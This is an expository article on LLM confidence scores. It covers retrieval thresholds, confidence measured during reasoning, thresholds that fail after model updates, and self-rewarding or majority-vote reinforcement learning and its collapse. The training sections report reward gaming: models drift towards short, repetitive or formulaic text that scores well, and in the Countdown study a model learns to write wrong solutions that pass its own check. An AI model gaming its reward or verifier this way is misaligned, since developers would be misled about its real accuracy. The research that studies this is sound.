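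The starting model's threshold was hard to use because few scores lay between 0.10 and 0.90, so moving the threshold across that range barely changed how often the system retrieved. A developer could get around this by setting the threshold much closer to 1, where tiny differences in score may still rank the answers. But fine-tuning also improved the ranking itself, which changing the threshold cannot do. The fine-tuning data included TriviaQA, so the 95% comes from questions very similar to those the model was trained to score itself on.

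### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

A reasoning model produces token probabilities throughout a long solution, and a system can read them at any point. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of Qwen2.5 7B on competition-style mathematics. They measured confidence by how sharply peaked the next-token probabilities were. One version was the original instruction-tuned model. The other three were trained further on the same set of problems: one by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's correct solutions, one by reinforcement learning with checked answers, and one by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the larger model's token probabilities for them.

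| Further training | AUROC before reasoning | Majority vote | Vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The first column of results shows how well confidence on the bare question predicted whether the majority answer would be right. The model trained with reinforcement learning had an AUROC of 0.320, so it tended to be more confident about problems it would fail. A system that sent its low-confidence problems to a stronger model would mostly send problems the model could have solved itself. But confidence measured after reasoning clearly improved the vote only for this model.

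More than half of that improvement came from only 30 problems, those of the 2025 AIME, where accuracy rose from 29.3% to 40.7%. The losses in the other two models are also hard to interpret, because discarding nine-tenths of the solutions leaves fewer votes, which could lower accuracy even if confidence were uninformative. There is more direct evidence of a problem in the distilled model, where confidence late in the solutions to the 2024 AIME problems was higher for wrong solutions than for right ones.

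Li and colleagues also tested early stopping, which stops generating a solution when the model's recent confidence drops too low and leaves that solution out of the vote. For the supervised model, cutting token use to 30% raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 18.8% to 26.9%. The model trained with reinforcement learning did best with half the tokens, at 25.1%, and its accuracy fell to 22.9% with 30% of the tokens.

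They address this by measuring confidence only where it is reliable, such as the last 40% of a solution if the model was trained with reinforcement learning, or the first 60% if it was distilled. For the model trained with reinforcement learning, this raised accuracy to 63.5% when the most confident 5% of solutions voted. They chose the positions using the 2024 AIME problems, which were also one of the four test sets. Early stopping is also difficult in practice, because no one can tell where the first 60% of a solution ends until the model has finished writing it.

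### Keeping a threshold after an update

These results suggest that a threshold can fail when a developer retrains or replaces the model. Suppose a company sends answers that score at least 0.90 straight to customers and passes the rest to staff. It chose 0.90 using labelled answers from version 1 of a model. The company keeps this threshold for version 2, which is more accurate but also more confident.

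| Out of 1,000 questions | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers overall | 770 | 820 |
| Answers above the threshold | 600 | 850 |
| Right answers among those | 570 (95%) | 748 (88%) |
| Wrong answers sent to customers | 30 | 102 |

The number of wrong answers sent to customers more than triples, but the figures the company is likely to watch improve. Benchmark accuracy rises, and staff review 150 answers instead of 400. Their corrections don't reveal the problem because the reviewers see only answers that score below the threshold.

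Changing the prompt can have the same effect. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a likelihood threshold to keep the error rate at or below 10%. When a new prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, 20.3% of the answers above the old threshold were wrong. Choosing a new threshold on examples with that prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the system then answered fewer questions. The paper attributes the increase in errors to lower likelihoods under the new prompt. That explains at most part of the increase, because a uniform drop in likelihood would let fewer answers through without making them less accurate.

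*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) found similar failures in scores that models write out as numbers. Old and new versions of three open models rated the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, compared with about 70% if the old and new rankings had been unrelated. The new Mistral model still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so its output looked normal.

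Zhang and Yang's proposed response depends on what changed. If all scores have shifted but kept their order, recalibration is enough. If the order has changed, someone must rescore the items, and if most scores are identical, the new judge shouldn't be used. About 200 test calls were enough to tell these cases apart, although Zhang and Yang chose the exact cut-offs after seeing some of the data. The new Mistral model still distinguished between items in code review, so a test on one task can't show whether a model is suitable for another.

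Developers can't rely on likelihoods to identify which answers an update has broken. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested this on five pairs of model versions. On GSM8K, the new version's confidence had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.78, depending on the pair, and the change in likelihood between versions did worse, at 0.51 to 0.65.

A simpler warning sign is the share of requests that get a different outcome after an update, such as an automatic answer instead of a review. *RADE* (2026) proposes this statistic, which would be at least 25% in the company's case. It shows that behaviour has changed but not whether the change is good, and it misses answers that go from right to wrong while their scores stay above the threshold. To catch those, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of labelled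 items and rerunning the model on them whenever the provider, model version or settings change.

### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

A system that only reads a score doesn't change the model. Training on the score is riskier, because the model can learn to score higher without becoming more accurate. Developers train on scores because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs known answers, which are expensive to obtain for hard problems. One substitute is majority voting, in which the model answers each problem several times and every reply that matches the most common answer earns a reward of 1. Another is to reward the model's confidence directly.

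He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that such rewards mainly sharpen what the model already favours. Let $p$ be the total probability of the majority answer. Putting a reward of 1 for that answer and 0 for all others into the formula for the ideally tuned model gives

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a probability of 0.55 becomes 0.77 after one full round, 0.90 after two and 0.96 after three. The numbers are the same whether the majority answer is Canberra or Sydney. He and colleagues prove that $p$ approaches 1 if the majority answer stays the same and every update raises its probability.

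Rewarding likelihood concentrates probability on particular wordings as well as particular meanings. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses training in which an answer's reward is its own log-probability. In the same formula, this reward raises every probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$, just as a strong typicality bias among raters would. In the Australian example, a model rewarded for likelihood would eventually settle on "Sydney", the most probable single text, whereas majority voting would usually reinforce Canberra.

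### Early gains, then collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B, a base model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding the model for agreeing with its majority answer worked as well as or better than training with the true answers on three sets of competition problems. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied four training settings for each of five kinds of reward, and the model eventually got worse under nearly every combination. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

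The rewards failed in different ways. With majority voting, performance declined slowly. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses very short, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewards that average confidence over tokens led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. In creative writing, *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) warns that confidence rewards push models towards common, formulaic text. Short, repetitive or formulaic responses can all have a high likelihood without being more accurate.

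To see what the early gains consist of, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time. On 22 of them, training increased the model's confidence in the answer it already favoured, whether that answer was right or wrong. On the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. This kind of training therefore helps most when the model's favoured answers are already mostly right.

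Differences between models fit this account. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on another model's reasoning kept receiving mostly correct rewards, while a base model of the same size received almost no correct rewards by step 200. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that majority voting stayed stable for a mathematics-specialised model on mathematics but collapsed for a general model on science questions.

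He and colleagues suggest using the time until collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training with true answers. The two were strongly related across seven models, and the collapse test used 5.6 times fewer tokens. Their version of the test does need an answer key, contrary to what they say, because they define collapse as the point at which fewer than 1% of rewards match those the true answers would give.

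### Where this training stays stable

Training stayed stable for 600 steps with 128 problems or fewer but collapsed with 512 or more. This makes majority voting better suited to test-time training, in which the model trains on the questions it has to answer. When He and colleagues did this with 40 competition problems, accuracy on those problems rose and held steady, and accuracy on a separate competition also improved.

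Even when training avoids collapse, it makes the majority answer to each of the 40 problems nearly certain, so agreement between samples stops distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A developer who wants to use semantic confidence on those problems should measure it before training.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation of why more problems make collapse more likely. Each problem mostly sharpens its own answer, but all problems also share parameters that can push every answer in the same direction. With more problems, each one gets a smaller share of the training and takes longer to sharpen, so a shared push has more time to grow. In a simplified model with two possible answers per problem, collapse begins at about

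$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

problems. Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial random push, $\lambda$ is how strongly the shared parameters affect each answer, and $G$ is smaller when the model starts out more confident. If the model answers each problem three times per update, a shared push grows only while the leading answers have a probability below about 0.79.

Removing the shared direction from a small Transformer prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. But the theory's forecasts for individual runs were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. Initial confidence protects only against this kind of collapse, and a model that starts out confidently wrong will stay wrong.

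### Why wrong votes can still help

Majority voting works as a training signal even though it rewards wrong answers whenever the majority is wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain this in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* by looking at whole batches of problems. Each update combines the training signals from many problems, and a problem's own signal accounts for less than 1% of the change in its output. If the wrong votes push the model in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel, while those of the right votes add up.

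They measured this on five models by comparing the direction of the update from majority votes with the direction from true answers, where a cosine of 1 means the directions are identical. After correction for sampling noise, the cosine was about 1 for every model. For one model, they then flipped 20% of the true labels. Flipping them at random left the cosine at about 1, but flipping the same share according to response length reduced it to 0.29. The cosine was also slightly below 1 for rewards that favour one kind of response on every problem, at 0.98 for a learned reward model and 0.97 for a confidence reward adjusted for length.

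This supports majority voting over likelihood as a training signal, but only where the model's errors are unrelated. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail where the same misconception affects many problems, much as pretraining can't filter out a consistent falsehood. Even in mathematics, training on true answers eventually worked better than training on majority votes. After 20 steps, Qwen3 4B's majority answer was right on 77.2% of MATH-500 problems when trained with voting and 84.5% when trained with true answers, up from 74.7% before training.

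### Self-training on implicit rewards

A model tuned with DPO can also supply its own preference labels. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had such a model write 16 responses to each prompt. They labelled the response with the highest implicit reward as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected, then ran DPO again on these pairs. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so their implicit rewards can be compared.

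The uncorrected implicit reward strongly favoured longer responses, and the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each character and adjusted it until the average length difference was close to zero (−21 characters). They also mixed in pairs from the original preference data so that the model would not learn only from its own scores.

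The measure of success was the share of prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's response to a reference response, statistically corrected for length. After two rounds, this share rose from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr 7B and from 18.2% to 27.6% for a Llama 3 8B model. In the first round, Zephyr reached 19.0% with the length penalty, 15.9% without it, and 14.9% with the penalty doubled. Results did not keep improving beyond three rounds.

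These gains are in approval from a model judge and don't show that the responses became more accurate. The length penalty worked because the researchers knew which bias to look for and could measure it without labels. If the implicit reward is also higher for a confident tone or a popular falsehood, balancing the lengths won't remove that bias, and the next round of DPO will strengthen it.

### Errors that nobody reviews

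When a system relies on confidence, the remaining errors are concentrated in the answers people are least likely to check. In the company's case, staff see 200 of the 230 wrong answers from version 1, and customers get the 30 that the model was most confident about. Some of those are likely to be common misconceptions, which a customer may also believe. Adaptive retrieval has the same weakness, because a confident false answer never triggers a search for the document that would correct it.

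Asking a model to check its own answers may not help if it makes the same mistake twice. In training, this becomes circular because the model's reward depends on its own answers. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that consensus among a model's answers does not independently guarantee that they are correct. It describes a safeguard that activates when right answers start to disappear from the votes, but even then the reward still depends on the model's answers.

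Self-checking works better when checking is much easier than solving. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. They rewarded Qwen3 models for solutions the models judged correct themselves. This worked much better than rewarding confidence, and one instruction-tuned model's accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. The model's verdicts became less accurate at first, as it learned to write wrong solutions that passed its own check, but their accuracy later recovered. Checking a sum is far easier than checking an obscure fact from memory, so the result may not carry over to factual questions.

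### When an imperfect score is worth using

The scores can still be useful despite these risks. Without them, developers would often review answers at random or not at all, and the starting Qwen model recovered half the benefit of retrieval at a quarter of the cost despite its poor calibration. Badly scaled scores are also easy to correct with labelled data. *IDRAAK* (2026), which uses GPT-4o mini to detect changes of meaning in technical requirements, reduced expected calibration errors of up to 0.464 to below 0.02 by fitting a simple curve. The main test used artificial requirements, so a company would need to fit the curve again on its own documents.

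The labelled data must come from the current model and prompt, use the kind of question that users ask, and include answers above the threshold. If the company checked 200 randomly chosen answers that had gone to customers, it would expect to find about 10 errors with version 1 and 24 with version 2. If the true error rate were still 5%, fewer than one in a thousand such checks would find 24 or more errors, so even this small sample would almost certainly expose the problem. The company could then raise the threshold, provided version 2's scores still rank right answers above wrong ones.

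This defence is weaker when the score is a training reward, because a check made before training is little evidence of the score's reliability afterwards. A developer can still benefit from the early gains by testing accuracy on a small labelled set throughout training and stopping when accuracy falls. The developer can't detect this fall from the reward, which keeps rising after accuracy starts to drop.

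### Which providers return log-probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can calculate all of its token probabilities. Closed models provide them less consistently, though the available evidence comes from users' reports on developer forums. According to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the company has not returned log-probabilities for its reasoning models since o1-preview. A 2026 thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

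Some OpenAI models return log-probabilities. A user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirmed that GPT-4.1 nano, which doesn't reason before answering, can return the 20 most likely tokens at each position. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who wanted confidence scores for classification labels got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off, but got an empty list when they also required the output to follow a fixed data format.

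In 2025, Jiri_Podivin reported in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* that a request to Gemini 2.0 Flash had failed. A reply confirmed that Gemini did not yet support log-probabilities through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface, which is only one way of reaching the model. These threads don't cover Anthropic's Claude models, and newer models from OpenAI and Google may differ.

A developer can therefore lose access to likelihood scores by turning on reasoning or changing the output format, even without changing provider. Semantic confidence is still available because it needs only the text of several sampled answers, but the developer has to pay for each answer.
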